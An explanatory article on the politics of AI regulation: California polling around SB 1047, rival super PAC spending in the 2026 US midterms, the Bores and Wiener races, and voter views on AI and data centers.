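Both sides in California hoped that polls would sway politicians. The American Prospect reported that CalChamber promoted a poll just before the last votes on SB 1047 in which opponents of the bill outnumbered supporters among likely voters. The legislature passed the bill anyway. Newsom then vetoed it, even though the YouGov poll had found nearly 80 percent support nationwide (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*).

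The amendments didn't follow the polls either. In August 2024, the AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported that Californians supported the bill as written by 65 percent to 25. They also wanted to keep each of the provisions the poll covered, most of which Anthropic had proposed changing. That same month, Wiener cut several of the provisions Anthropic wanted changed. He needed Newsom's signature, and a governor can safely ignore a bill's popularity if hardly anyone will vote against him for doing so.

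### Who spent money on the 2026 elections, and on what messages?

The campaign over state AI laws produced two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted a single, light federal standard. Public First wanted stricter oversight and opposed preempting state laws until federal rules were strong enough to replace them. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit, and the totals raised from Scripps News (2026).

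| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| Raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Many of the ads didn't mention AI. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had campaigned in 2024 on whatever mattered to local voters. Its ads for a Texas Republican promised a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. The network's first ad against Alex Bores, in December 2025, warned about innovation and jobs, but later ones attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that serves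 the immigration authorities.

The group's spokesman still talked to reporters about winning the race against China. The group evidently found that argument more useful with journalists and policymakers than with Democratic primary voters in Manhattan. This doesn't prove that the argument fails with the public, since the same tactic had worked for cryptocurrency. But it means that a win for one of the group's candidates is poor evidence that voters accepted the argument.

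The win rates are even less informative. NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance can expect 42 victories without changing any votes. Public First's lower rate doesn't show that its message failed either, because its candidates may have faced harder races. A fair test would compare each result with a forecast made before the groups spent any money.

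Winners also don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed. The group also spent heavily on candidates who lost, including more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina.

### Why did Bores lose and Wiener win?

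Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat in June. With most votes counted, Micah Lasher had 39 percent and Bores 35, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, but groups concerned with AI safety spent over $19 million for him.

Lasher had other advantages. He was endorsed by Jerry Nadler, his mentor, who held the seat, and by Governor Hochul, for whom he had worked. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave at least $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race in November to 31 percent the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped Bores by bringing him national publicity, but the margin was four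 points, so they could also have decided the race against him.

Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act, so the result can't have been a verdict on it. He also supported a national moratorium on building data centers, so voters who wanted an AI industry ally had little reason to choose him. In his victory speech, he promised to take no instructions from either AI company whose allies had spent money on the race.

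The defeat could still frighten other politicians. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties feared a repeat of Fairshake's campaign. But the victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and in October the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

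Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won their House races in November with help from Public First. Wiener had written SB 1047 and SB 53, so his win shows that a sponsor of such bills can be elected, even in the state where opponents had predicted an exodus of companies. But by late June, after California's primary, Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed, so Wiener's win doesn't show whether he could have survived a campaign like the one Bores faced.

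Technology companies and investors were more successful in California's legislative races. They spent at least $50 million, mostly on moderate Democrats, and almost all of their favored candidates won, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats*. These legislators will vote on any successor to SB 53. Their donors differ on AI, though. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and a main funder of one of the biggest groups, also financed ads for Bores and wanted to halt new data centers until AI had more rules.

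### What did voters say about AI in November 2026?

NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters could give that answer because they worried about their children, their jobs or human extinction.

Few voters based their vote on AI. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the issues that had driven people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called data centers a major factor. Both findings can be true if data centers influenced many voters but decided very few votes. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

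Opposition to data centers crossed party lines. The side against development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent of all respondents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and the survey did not list catastrophe as a common reason.

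Jobs were a separate worry. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said young union members in Michigan feared that AI would destroy the careers they were just starting. This fear, like the complaints about water and electricity, gives politicians a reason to act against AI companies, but not specifically to require safety frameworks for frontier models.

The public mostly expresses fear of catastrophe when a pollster raises the subject. In AIPI's June poll, 84 percent agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. Some politicians raised the subject themselves. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator reelected in Georgia, spoke on election night of technology billionaires building bunkers while warning of human extinction.

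The data center votes are also the closest thing to a ballot-box test of the race argument. Limits on computing power could slow American AI more than a disclosure law does, and voters imposed them almost everywhere they had the chance. The test is imperfect, though, because a town that rejects a data center avoids the noise and water use itself, while any loss to China is spread across the whole country, and the company can usually build elsewhere.
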